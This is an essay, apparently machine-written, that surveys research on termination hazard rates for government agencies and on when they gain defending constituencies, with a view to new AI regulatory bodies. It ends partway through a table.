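# How quickly new government agencies gain constituencies that defend them

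## What a protective constituency is and how its growth can be dated

Governments create agencies by statute or executive order and can abolish them by the same means. Scholars of politics and public administration have argued since at least 1950 about how often that happens and what prevents it. The early view was that agencies hardly ever close. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) likened them to politicians, writing that "few die and none retire".

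Scholars usually explained agencies' survival by outside support. Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote in 1950 that every agency looks to legislators, clients and other interested groups for the power to keep going. Downs and the political scientist Theodore Lowi later added that these ties strengthen with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, trace this idea and point out that nobody had properly tested it. Agencies also turned out to be less durable than the theory implied. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that by 1997 the US government had ended more than half of its post-1945 agencies. A new agency therefore runs a real risk of closure, so it matters how soon it finds people who will defend it. This now applies to the bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

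### Who counts as a defender

A protective constituency is a set of organised people or bodies outside an agency's leadership who will work, pay or vote to stop a government from abolishing or weakening the agency.

- Recipients of money or services. Union veterans of the American Civil War, who drew federal pensions, swelled the membership of the Grand Army of the Republic, and it set up a committee in Washington to lobby Congress and the Pension Bureau.
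- Regulated firms. Trucking companies fought the 1980 law that loosened the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over entry and prices in their trade, since that control kept competitors out.
- Professions and contractors. Chemonics and DAI, two companies that ran projects for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), joined a lawsuit in February 2025 against the freeze on foreign aid.
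- Staff unions. Two unions representing USAID employees sued in the same month to stop the government from dismantling the agency.
- Legislators. The first Trump administration proposed folding the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funds research on how well medical care works, into the National Institutes of Health. Congress rejected the idea for 2018 and again for 2019, according to *Show Me the Money! Trends in Funding for Health Services Research*.
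- State officials. Governors, whose budgets lean on federal Medicaid money, have been strong allies of that health insurance program for people on low incomes.

A group with a stake in an agency's work may defend the agency or oppose it. Farmers were the natural clients of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, but the conservative Farm Bureau Federation consistently opposed it, and Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed the agency.

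People who benefit from a program do not necessarily defend it. Congress enacted Social Security, the federal pension program, in 1935. When opponents inside and outside the government attacked it during the Second World War, it did not yet have a strong constituency of pensioners, and its own officials did most of the defending. Safety regulators have even more trouble gaining defenders, because their benefits are spread so thinly over the public that few people have reason to organise to keep them. People also don't know whom to credit when an accident, such as a toaster fire, doesn't happen.

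Approval in opinion polls is even weaker evidence. A protective constituency is defined by what people will give up, and answering a pollster doesn't require them to give up anything. A large majority might like an agency but never write a letter about it.

The creating coalition, meaning the legislators, officials and groups who set the agency up, is harder to distinguish from a protective constituency because, as Lewis observes, it goes on promoting the agency, seeking bigger budgets for it and protecting it. But its members are there from the first day, so their presence isn't evidence of growth, and they can lose power. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory body on science, in 1972. According to Carpenter and Lewis, Democrats overlooked the office's expansion into areas such as health care while they controlled Congress, but Republicans resented it and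 closed the office in 1995, after winning their majority. An agency can therefore survive for 23 years more because of a friendly majority than because it has gained defenders.

Legal protection is also distinct from a constituency. Ending an agency established by statute takes another statute, and some agencies also have secure funding or leaders whom a president cannot easily remove. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies insulated from presidential control last longer than others. In his 2002 study, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. He gives two reasons: only legislators can end statutory agencies, and these agencies can more easily cultivate supporters on the congressional committees that authorise and fund them. Only the second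 reason involves a constituency, and the estimate does not separate the two effects.

### Termination and loss of capacity

Termination here means the formal end of an agency or program, not a new name or a move to another department. Some cases are hard to classify. In 1995 Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its personnel and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of that service's people and work moved into the US Geological Survey. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears whole, or if its name, location and functions all change. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies and found that some treat a change of name alone as a termination, while others count only outright abolition. The annual termination rates in these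 studies run from 0.4% to 3.1%. The differing definitions make the raw rates unsafe to compare, but they cannot explain the whole gap, because the studies also cover different countries and periods.

An agency loses capacity when cuts to its staff, money, powers or output leave it able to do less, though it still legally exists. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) list the methods: leaving posts empty, not appointing permanent leaders, sidelining experts, moving resources elsewhere, loading the agency with busywork and damaging its reputation. They find examples under Nixon and Reagan as well as Trump.

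USAID was more than sixty years old and had contractors, unions and legislators on its side, but these defenders and its statute preserved little beyond its legal existence. Congress wrote the agency into statute in 1998, and a president has no authority to abolish it alone. Yet by September 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025) described its role in the past tense. Miolene (2026) reported in *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of $19.2 Billion USAID Funds* that in May 2026 the "now-gutted" agency notified Congress that it had up to $19.2 billion to spend on closing out aid awards. Objections came quickly, but only from Democrats.

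### The hazard rate

Researchers measure the risk of termination with a hazard rate, which is the chance that a government will terminate an agency in the next year, given that the agency has survived to its present age. For a group of agencies, the rate is the number terminated during a year divided by the number that existed at the start of that year.

| Year of life | Agencies at the start | Terminated during the year | Hazard rate |
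|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 81 | 4 | about 5% |

An agency's risk of closing is 10% in each of the first two years and 5% in the third. Fewer agencies close in the second year than in the first because fewer remain. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95) gives the share that still exist after three years, 77%.

The drop to 5% has at least two possible causes. The survivors may have gained defenders, or the weakest agencies may have disappeared in the first two years, leaving a sturdier group even though no single agency is safer than when it was created. The second process is called sorting, and the table can't distinguish it from the first. The table also doesn't show cuts to surviving agencies, so it would look the same if the government had fired half the staff at twenty of them.

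### Dating a constituency

Hazard rates therefore cannot show when defenders arrive, and researchers have seldom measured support directly. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011 but acknowledge that they did not measure political support. They suggest close case studies instead. Such studies can use four events that leave a record: the first organised group that backs the agency, the first testimony or letter in its defence, the first serious attack that fails, and the first cut that legislators reverse.

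AHRQ's early history gives two possible dates for when it gained effective defenders. Its predecessor, the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, began in 1989. Back surgeons resented its efforts to discipline medical practice, and the Republicans who took over the House after the 1994 election were receptive to their complaints. In 1995 the House voted to eliminate the agency's funding. The agency survived with a smaller budget and stopped writing clinical guidelines. *AHRQ’s digital healthcare research program* recounts that Congress reauthorised it under its present name in 1999. The agency had effective defenders at about six years old if the test is surviving the first attack, or at ten if the test is a positive vote of confidence. Neither date shows when the defenders were first ready to act, and the first doesn't account for what the agency gave up to survive.

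Each marker can mislead. A supportive group may be a renamed version of the lobby that fought for the agency's creation, so it is worth checking whether its members took part in that fight. Testimony depends on when a committee chair holds a hearing and whom the chair invites, and agency officials can ask allies to write letters.

An attack on an agency can fail for reasons unrelated to its defenders, so failed attacks are weaker evidence of a constituency than they seem. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse. When Republicans tried to eliminate the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress in 1996 that dismantling it would save little in the long run and cost more in the short run, since most of its programs would have to continue. Lewis also found that the hazard of termination was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency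 as when control was divided. An agency might survive an attack at age four because the other party held the Senate.

Some research supports treating reversed budget cuts as a sign of a constituency. Meier and Van Lohuizen (1978), in *Bureaus, Clients, and Congress*, compared 20 bureaus in the Department of Agriculture over fiscal years 1971 to 1976 and found that those with strong support from interest groups and members of Congress avoided cuts and grew quickly. Budgets are therefore a reasonable sign of support, but this finding does not show whether the support or the growth came first, since a growing bureau also has more to offer potential supporters. A budget can also recover because the economy did.

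The worst problem with all four markers is that people often organise only once someone proposes abolition or deep cuts, a pattern known as mobilisation under threat. An agency that nobody has attacked therefore shows no defenders. It may have none, or so many that no opponent thinks an attack worth trying. For the same reason, the first visible defence shows only that a constituency had formed by that date. If the House had attacked the health research agency in 2001 instead of 1995, the same supporters might have appeared, and a historian would have concluded that the constituency took twelve years to form.

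Slow attrition makes this worse, because there may be no event that can be dated. An administration that wants to repeal a rule must usually publish its plan and face a court challenge, which gives defenders a place to object. Freeman and Jacobs point out that US law exempts agency management and personnel from those rulemaking requirements. People defending an agency's staffing have no comparable public docket.

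### The argument about young agencies

Put together, these ideas yield a common argument about new AI bodies, which has five premises.

1. Agencies are most at risk of termination when they are young.
2. The risk falls because defenders gather.
3. Defenders gather at a roughly known pace.
4. That pace holds for regulators and testing bodies.
5. AI bodies are like other regulators and testing bodies.

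It concludes that AI bodies are exposed for about their first decade.

The argument needs all its premises to hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails. If sorting explains the falling risk, young agencies are still in danger, but waiting for supporters will not make any given agency safer. If regulators attract defenders more slowly than agencies that hand out money, the exposed period lasts well over ten years. Because the first premise concerns termination, the argument could also be sound and still not explain what happened to USAID.

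The evidence for the figure of a decade is weaker than the figure's frequent use suggests. Kuipers and colleagues describe an agency as having secured its resources and support base after "more than a decade", but this is part of a hypothesis about organisational "adolescence", an idea from research on business firms. Neither they nor the researchers who studied firms counted an agency's defenders.

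That hypothesis is also in tension with the opening premise. It holds that an agency is fairly safe in its first few years, because its creators are still in office, and that the danger comes later, when they have left and new support has not yet formed. Carpenter and Lewis make a similar point against Downs, arguing that if politicians are good at protecting the agencies they create, an agency should be safest when it is brand new. They mention a hybrid in which the risk starts low, rises as the founding coalition dissolves and falls again as the agency builds a new one. On that account, an agency is most at risk after it loses its first protectors and before it gains new ones, and a new agency may not have reached that period yet. The studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed disagree even on whether being new helps or harms an agency's chances of survival.

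## The age at which agencies are most often abolished

The first premise, that agencies are most at risk when they are young, follows from the old claim that ties to clients strengthen with age. Lowi wrote, in a line Lewis quotes, that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive". Carpenter and Lewis turned this into the claim that the hazard rate should be highest just after an agency opens and fall every year after that.

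Theories of agency design imply the opposite, that an agency is safest when new. Terry Moe argued in 1989, as did Mathew McCubbins and colleagues, that legislators build protections into an agency because they expect to lose power one day. If the risk of abolition first rises and then falls, as in the hybrid account, whether young agencies are most at risk depends on what "young" means.

### Counting closures

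Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed the agencies that existed inside the executive departments in 1923 and checked which of them still existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies, 148 had survived and 27 had gone, a loss of 15% in fifty years, or about 0.3% a year.

Later papers sometimes use the wrong base for this figure. Lewis compares the 27 deaths with a total of 421 agencies, which would make the loss only 6%. But that total counts every agency that appears on either of Kaufman's lists, and 246 of them did not exist in 1923. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives the right percentage.

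Kaufman could hardly have found a high death rate among young agencies with his method, because an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither of his lists. Many of the agencies on the 1923 list were already decades old, so they had survived any dangers that young agencies face. Kaufman admitted that the selection heavily favoured continuity. He showed that old agencies in executive departments seldom closed, which Downs, Lowi and most of their critics could all accept.

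Lewis fixed the problem by tracking agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies, to list 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. Lewis reports this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short summary of his work. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8% of them closed in an average year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

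Lewis did not say how old agencies were when they closed. He tried several ways of estimating how the risk of closure changes with age but judged them inconclusive, so he used a Cox model, which estimates how other factors raise or lower that risk without estimating the effect of age. Carpenter and Lewis returned to the same data to find how the risk changes with age. They dropped the agencies that Congress or the president had set up as temporary, two courts, and a few others that did not belong, which left 398. Of these, 227 had closed by the end of 1997, and the median lifespan was 12 years.

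### A politician who learns from bad news

Carpenter and Lewis used a model to predict that the hazard of abolition would rise and then fall with an agency's age, before they looked for that pattern. In the model, one politician creates an agency and then repeatedly decides whether to close it.

1. The politician does not know how good the new agency is. It may fail, meaning that it bungles a task that everyone wanted done, or it may defect, meaning that it acts against the politician's wishes. Each agency has its own fixed rate of failures and defections. The politician knows only the average across agencies.
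2. Failures and defections are rare and arrive at random. The model treats them as a Poisson process, in which an agency that averages λ events a year has exactly k events in t years with probability e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!.
3. Each event costs the politician something, and the size of the cost varies. The politician keeps a running total of these losses and subtracts what an average agency would have cost by the same age. The remainder, S(t), jumps after every scandal and drifts down in quiet years.
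4. The politician closes the agency the first time S(t) crosses a threshold.

The second step makes learning slow. An agency that blunders once every five years on average has a 37% chance of a clean record in its first five years, and one that blunders twice as often still has a 14% chance. A politician who sees five quiet years therefore can't be sure which kind the agency is. Carpenter and Lewis defend the assumption of rare events by pointing out that journalists seldom report on agencies unless something has gone wrong, and that constituents rarely write in to praise one.

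The threshold in the fourth step is

g* = α / [π(Λπ − α)] + C

where C is the cost of closing the agency, α is the agency's combined rate of failures and defections, Λ is the yearly loss from an average agency, and π is larger when the typical loss is smaller. The first term is positive, so the threshold lies above C. Because closure is hard to reverse, it pays to wait for more evidence even after the losses have passed its bare cost. The formula has an oddity, which is that it contains α, the very thing the politician is supposed to be finding out. It is more useful for showing which way things push (a higher closing cost means a higher threshold) than as a rule that anyone could apply.

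Some invented numbers show why the closure rate rises and then falls. Suppose an average agency costs its creator 1 unit a year, and an agency is closed once its accumulated cost above that average reaches a threshold of 4. An agency that costs 2 units a year reaches the threshold after about four years, and one that costs 1.5 units reaches it after about eight. One that costs half a unit moves further from the threshold every year and will probably never reach it. Few agencies close at first because even the bad ones need time to build up a record. Closures become more common as the bad ones reach the threshold, then become rare again because most of the remaining agencies are good.

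Carpenter and Lewis state that the hazard starts at exactly zero. Under their assumptions it should start slightly above zero, because a single disaster in the first week could be large enough to cross the threshold. This makes little difference to the hump.

The model has no lobby groups. Clients matter only through C, because a government that wants to close an agency may have to buy off the people who depend on it. C does not grow as the agency ages, so the hazard in the model falls even though agencies gain no supporters.

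It also follows that agencies whose output is easy to see should reach their peak risk sooner, because politicians learn about them faster, and that closures should come soon after visible failures. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which oversaw savings and loan associations, fits the second prediction because Congress abolished it in the summer of 1989, after hundreds of those lenders had collapsed. Carpenter and Lewis did not test either prediction across their data.

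### Where the peak falls

The unadjusted hazard of abolition starts above zero, peaks at about five years and then declines unevenly, with a second bump at 28 years. That bump may be noise, because few agencies in the data lasted that long.

To adjust for politics and the economy, Carpenter and Lewis fitted a log-logistic curve. The share of agencies still open at age t is

1 / [1 + (t/m)^(1/σ)]

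where m is the median lifespan and σ sets the shape. If σ is 1 or more, the hazard falls from the start, as Downs and Lowi claimed. If σ is below 1, the hazard rises to a single peak and then falls, and the peak comes at age

m × (1/σ − 1)^σ

Their estimate of σ is 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05. Using the median of 12 years, the peak is 12 × (1/0.74 − 1)^0.74 = 12 × 0.46, or about 5.5 years. The same two numbers give the hazard at any other age:

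| Age in years | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 5.5 (peak) | 6.3% |
| 12 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 3.5% |

The hazard curve is very flat around its peak, varying by less than one percentage point between the ages of 2 and 12, so the exact peak year matters much less than one would expect from the debate over it. On this curve, 44% of agencies close within ten years, with the risk spread over the whole decade.

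The figure of 5.5 years is also uncertain because it depends on the median lifespan of 12 years. That median covers all 398 agencies, including 171 that were still open in 1997, so the true median is probably longer. The peak moves in proportion to the median, so a median of 18 years would put the peak at about 8 years.

The age at which the risk of abolition peaks varies between agencies. In a log-logistic model like Carpenter and Lewis's, each factor scales an agency's whole lifespan up or down, including the age of peak risk. They estimate that an agency created by statute lasts about three times as long as an otherwise similar one created by executive order, so its risk peaks about three times as late. If the risk peaked at age 4 for the agency created by executive order, it would peak at about 12 for the one created by statute.

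This may be why the paper contains several answers. In the abstract, Carpenter and Lewis put the peak at 5 years. Their fitted curves peak between 5 and 12 years. In the conclusion they write that agencies are most at risk 12 years after creation, "according to our best estimate", and they do not explain the change.

They also ran a model that imposes almost no shape on the hazard. It has a separate term for each of the first 20 years of life and compares each year with all ages above 20. The early peak comes at year 2 or year 5, and the data can't distinguish between them. In both years the odds of closure are roughly double those for agencies over 20 years old, while in year 1 they are about the same. Year 19 has the highest estimate of all, though only slightly, and year 12 is nearly as high as year 5. These later estimates are imprecise because fewer agencies were left by then.

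The case against Downs and Lowi depends a good deal on whether agencies are less likely to be abolished in year 1 than in year 5. The test of that difference gives a statistic of 2.71, which only just reaches the 10% level and falls short of the 3.84 required at the conventional 5% level. The test also overstates the evidence a little, because Carpenter and Lewis chose year 5 for comparison after seeing that it was a high point. They nonetheless call the two years statistically distinguishable. The evidence for a fall after year 5 is stronger, since the hazards in years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16 are all lower than in year 5 at the 5% level.

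The log-logistic result looks much firmer, since 0.74 is five standard errors below 1. But a log-logistic hazard can only fall from the start or rise to a single peak and then fall. A hazard that stayed level for ten years and then dropped would fit neither shape, and it could easily produce an estimate below 1. Carpenter and Lewis also report that their fitted models tend to put the hazard too high at early ages and too low at later ones.

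Boin and colleagues followed 63 federal organisations that began between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Nineteen of them (30%) lasted five years or less, and 54% lasted no more than 12, but 20 lasted at least 50. Those counts imply that about 7% closed each year up to age 5, about 6% a year from then to age 12, and only about 1% a year between 12 and 50. Here too, the risk of closure seems to have been high for the first dozen years and much lower afterwards. There is no sign that the youngest agencies were safer, although the counts are too coarse to rule out a safe first year.

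All 63 organisations started within four years of each other, however, so the effect of their age can't be separated from the effect of events at the time. Those that closed by age 12 did so as the Depression ended and the country went to war and then demobilised. Some were relief bodies that no longer had unemployed people to help. Democrats held the presidency and Congress throughout those years, so a change of party doesn't explain the early closures.

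Research on other countries tends to show the same pattern. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, compared studies from both sides of the Atlantic and concluded that "adolescence", which they place between five and ten years, is a hazardous age for agencies and old age is safer. They add that researchers disagree about why.

An agency is more likely to be abolished in roughly its first twelve years than when it is twenty or thirty years old. Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that a brand-new agency is safer than a five-year-old one. Nobody has identified a single year in which the risk is highest.

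### What raises or lowers the risk at any age

An agency's age affects its risk of abolition less than who created it, how they created it and who holds power now. Carpenter and Lewis estimated these effects with a Cox model. They found that an agency created by statute has about a third of the yearly risk of abolition of one created by executive order (coefficient −1.04, hazard ratio 0.35).

| Condition | Compared with | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
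|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | Created by executive order | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Created by departmental order | Created by executive order | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| One party holds Congress and the presidency | Divided government | 1.65 | 1.18 to 2.30 |
| President from a different party than at creation | President from the same party | 1.62 | 1.16 to 2.26 |
| Full party reversal | Creators' party still in full control | 3.5 | not available |

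Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that a statute roughly halves the risk compared with a departmental order. Lewis's earlier finding that a statute cuts the risk by half is consistent with this, because he compared statutory agencies with all others combined.

Other researchers have not always found that statutes help. Kaufman saw no difference between agencies with and without them. Among the New Deal organisations, those created by statute lived 37 years on average and the rest 23, but the difference disappeared when Boin and colleagues adjusted for other features. The 1946–1997 data set is much larger and deserves more weight. Even so, an agency with a statute has already won majority support in Congress, which may explain some of its advantage.

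The New Deal data also show that the same feature can raise the risk of abolition at one age and lower it at another. Organisations run by a board or commission were at higher risk than those with a single head until they were about six and a half years old, and at lower risk after that. Independence from a parent department showed the same pattern, with the switch at about five and a half years. Lewis, by contrast, had found that such features protect agencies throughout their lives.

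The figure for a full party reversal describes an agency created when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and now facing a government in which the other party holds both. It is the sum of the coefficients for a different president (0.48), a different House majority (−0.32) and the extra effect of a complete switch (1.10), which is 1.26, converted to a ratio of 3.5 (e^1.26). The ratio rises to 5.8 if the comparison is with a divided government in which the party that created the agency still holds the House and the presidency. Using the earlier version of the data, Lewis estimated that agencies under such a reversal are about 20% less likely to last ten years.

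These ratios rest on little data. Between 1946 and 1997, Republicans held both Congress and the presidency only in 1953 and 1954, so every full reversal in the data involves either older agencies that faced Eisenhower's first Congress or agencies created in those two years. In the model, a Republican president and a Republican House also each roughly double the hazard, whichever party created the agency. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that an agency created by Democrats has almost 14 times its previous risk once Republicans control Congress and the presidency, while an agency created by Republicans is in no more danger under Democrats than it was under its creators. The exact numbers are unreliable, but the direction is plausible, and the separate effect of a change of president rests on many more years of data.

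Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies are less likely to be abolished when the federal deficit is larger, even though politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. A budget about $100 billion closer to surplus, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a hazard of abolition about 50% higher. They attribute this to the upfront costs of closure, which include severance pay, moving costs, and spending on other things to win over people who object. This finding is less secure than their political ones, because the deficit effect in the Cox model nearly disappeared when they controlled for the number of new agencies created each year. The effect held up better in their other models.

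Kuipers and colleagues cite a study of British agencies by Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty in which high public debt raised the risk of termination for agencies in their third to seventh years but lowered it for very young and older ones. This is a second hint, from a different country and a different test, that agencies are most vulnerable a few years after they are created.

### What the studies count as a death

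All these rates depend on the rule for deciding when an agency has ended. Carpenter and Lewis closely followed the rule in Lewis's 2002 study, which required a termination to involve a new name, new functions, and changes in personnel and organisation.

An agency can meet that test even if most of its work continues elsewhere. The Wilson Quarterly notes that President Nixon's Council on Economic Policy opened in 1973 and was absorbed a year later into a new Economic Policy Board. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the federal government often ends agencies but rarely gives up the commitments those agencies carried out. They do not report how many of their 227 terminated agencies had their work moved elsewhere, so the number whose work stopped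 could be far smaller.

Their own estimates suggest that reorganisation accounts for a good share. An agency's risk of abolition was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilise the country. The risk also rose by about 8% for each additional agency the government created that year, as one would expect if new agencies were replacing old ones. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, ended four existing law enforcement agencies.

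Whether such cases should count depends on the research question. Kuipers and colleagues attribute the disagreement over definitions to two groups of researchers. Those interested in political control treat almost any restructuring as an ending, because politicians have decided to change who runs what. Some even count the 1998 renaming of the Dutch air traffic control body. Those interested in institutions say an agency survives if it persists in some form. They would treat the Tennessee Valley Authority as one continuous body, although it began by working on flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric dams and became a nuclear power company. The broad definition of an ending is also practical, because the standard statistical methods need each agency to be classed as either existing or ended in a given year.

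Lewis defends counting reorganisations as agency deaths because structure decides who influences policy. An agency's place in the government and the number of political appointees above it affect what it does, so a transfer can change policy even if every employee keeps their job. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a measure of political control, but it is less persuasive for a study of protective constituencies. A group that depends on a program may not bother to fight a merger that leaves the program running, and the data would then record the agency as dead, implying that it had no defenders.

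The rule also does not count agencies as abolished when budget cuts have made them ineffectual. Carpenter and Lewis argue that this is rare and often comes shortly before formal abolition.

Identifying new agencies raises the same problem, and it affects their recorded ages directly. Lewis counted an agency as new if it had a new name and different functions from any earlier one. He therefore counted the National Archives and Records Service as new in 1949, although it kept much of the character of the National Archives Establishment, which had existed since 1934. He left out the Social Security Administration, which became independent in 1994, because it kept its name. Some of the one- and two-year-old agencies in these studies were older organisations that had kept their staff and clients. If inherited clients offer any protection, the measured risk of abolition for young agencies is lower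 than the risk for an agency that starts from nothing.

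## Why the risk falls with age

Governments are less likely to close an agency once it is more than about twelve years old. This may be because agencies gain defenders as they age, but at least three other processes would produce the same fall in risk. The most vulnerable agencies may have closed early, leaving the sturdier ones. Politicians may have finished learning which agencies are bad. The survivors may also have outlasted several changes of governing party.

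### Programs and the majorities that enacted them

Some of the best evidence on how political protection changes with age comes from programs rather than agencies. In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced 2,059 US domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. In a typical year the government restructured or ended 4–5% of them. It ended about 1% of programs a year during their first ten years, and a smaller share after that.

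Berry and colleagues' rates imply that about 60% of programs change or die within 20 years, although they state that every program does. At 4.5% a year, the share that survives 20 years unchanged is 0.955^20, or about 40%. The share that changes or dies is 56% if the rate is 4% and 64% if it is 5%. Adding 5% twenty times gives 100%, but each year's risk applies only to the programs that remain unchanged.

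If 1% of programs end each year, about 90% still exist after ten years, compared with only 56% of agencies on the curve that Carpenter and Lewis fitted. The two figures use different definitions and cover different periods, but a gap this wide fits the observation that governments close agencies much more readily than they drop commitments. It also suggests that some groups defend a program rather than the agency that runs it, since a group that wants a grant to continue may not care which office pays it.

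Their main finding is about the party that held the majority when Congress enacted a program. When that party later loses seats, its programs are in more danger, and young programs are in the most. In their model, the effect of seat losses on the logarithm of the risk is

8.46 − 0.34 × age

These numbers make sense only if seat losses enter as a fraction of the chamber, so that a ten-point loss is 0.10. If they entered as percentage points, that loss would multiply a one-year-old program's risk by e^81. As a fraction, it multiplies the risk by e^0.812, or about 2.3. The multiplier falls to about 1.7 at age 10 and 1.2 at age 20, and the effect disappears at about age 25. A ten-point loss is somewhat smaller than the House Democrats' loss of 54 of 435 seats in 1994.

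The figure of 25 years is less certain than the decline itself. Only programs created in 1978 or earlier could reach that age before the data ended in 2003. The formula is also a straight line, so beyond 25 years it implies that a program becomes safer when its creators lose seats, which is hard to believe.

The constituency explanation predicts this decline, because a program with recipients in most districts no longer depends on the party that created it. But sorting would also produce it. If a hostile majority ends the programs it most dislikes at its first chance, the remaining programs will be ones it doesn't much mind, so later seat losses will matter less.

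### Four explanations for the same curve

Learning, as in Carpenter and Lewis's model, makes an agency safer through its record, even if nobody would lobby for it.

The risk from a change of party depends on how many hostile governments an agency has survived, rather than on its age. A new agency has usually existed only under the people who created it, so its first hostile government is a test. If it is still open after two or three such governments, its opponents either can't close it or don't want to. They may also have appointed their own people and changed what the agency does, which leaves them less to object to. An agency whose creators stay in power for twenty years may be almost as exposed at the end of that time as it was in its first year.

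Sorting can make the average risk of closure fall with age even if no agency changes. Suppose a government creates 1,000 agencies, half with a 20% chance of closing each year and half with a 2% chance, and these chances never change.

| Start of year | High-risk agencies left | Low-risk agencies left | Share closing that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11% |
| 6 | 164 | 452 | 6.8% |
| 11 | 54 | 409 | 4.1% |
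| 21 | 6 | 334 | 2.3% |

The average risk falls from 11% to about 4% in ten years, even though no agency becomes safer. Someone who saw only the last column could easily mistake this fall for the result of coalition-building.

If each agency's own risk is constant, sorting can only lower the average risk over time. It could therefore explain the decline after the dangerous years, but not a safe first year or two. If the risk really does rise before it falls, there must also be another cause.

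The constituency explanation is the premise itself: defenders accumulate and raise the price of closure, so an individual agency becomes safer with time.

The explanations also overlap. An agency may survive its first hostile government because it has defenders, but agencies may also differ from the start in how easily they attract them. If half of all new agencies pay grants and half inspect appliances, and governments close most of the inspectors early, the old agencies will have plenty of supporters because most of them pay grants. Their support would not show that the inspectors would have gained defenders if they had lasted longer.

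### Whether politicians learn which agencies work

British evidence counts against the idea that ministers learn which agencies perform badly and close them. James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied the UK's executive agencies, which deliver services on behalf of ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than agencies that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially when those agencies attracted a lot of media attention.

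This doesn't rule out learning. A minister may learn more from a newspaper scandal than from a table of targets, which could partly explain the finding about media attention. James and colleagues instead interpret the closures as ministers trying to make their mark.

Britain's new coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats was supposed to learn from its 2010 review of public bodies. It said it had applied three tests to each body, based on whether its work required technical skill, political impartiality or independent fact-finding. A House of Commons committee found that departments had applied the tests inconsistently and in some cases perhaps not at all.

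O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, looked for other factors that might explain the government's decisions on the 901 bodies in the review. The strongest predictor was whether a body was purely advisory. Advisory bodies, which are mostly panels of experts and seldom have their own budgets, were nearly five times less likely to survive than others. Closing one costs little and still allows a minister to announce that there are fewer public bodies.

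Some individual cases fit the learning account better. Parliament created OFLOT, the regulator for the new National Lottery, in 1993. In 1997 a parliamentary committee criticised its director-general, who resigned in early 1998 after a libel case between two companies that had competed to run the lottery. That April the government announced that it would replace OFLOT with a commission.

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) attributes the closure both to these failings and to the Labour government that took office in 1997 and wanted stronger powers over the lottery's operator. OFLOT was about five years old, and its public failure and first hostile government came within months of each other, so its history can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

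### When an agency's creators leave office

Most of the New Deal closures do not fit Carpenter and Lewis's finding that a president from a different party raises the risk. Of the 63 bodies that Boin and colleagues followed, 47 had closed by 2007, and 83% of those closures came under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, closed none of the 63.

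Greasley and Hanretty tested the effect of party directly in Britain, following 723 arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) from 1985 to 2008. Governments ended 420 of them, about 7% a year. The study placed governments on a left–right scale by analysing budget speeches, then measured for each year how far the current government was from the one that had created each body.

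They expected political distance to have a large effect, because a British government with a majority has no separate president to block it, but they found almost none. A one-standard-deviation increase in it multiplied the risk by 1.00 (95% range about 0.89 to 1.12). O'Leary likewise found that bodies created under Labour were no more likely to be casualties of the 2010 review than those created under the Conservatives.

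These results may not conflict with the finding that ministers close their predecessors' agencies. Greasley and Hanretty left executive agencies, which James and colleagues studied, out of their data. The minister can also change while the party stays in power, as when one Labour minister succeeds another, so a young agency may be losing a particular patron rather than a friendly party.

In *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018) examined 142 independent US federal agencies, 74 of which had closed by the end of 2011. They estimated a separate hazard of closure for each of four age bands. Converting their coefficients into ratios gives each band's risk relative to that of agencies under three years old.

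| Age in years | Adjusted for agency design, budgets and war | Also adjusted for mission changes, number of agencies and founding president |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 to 9 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
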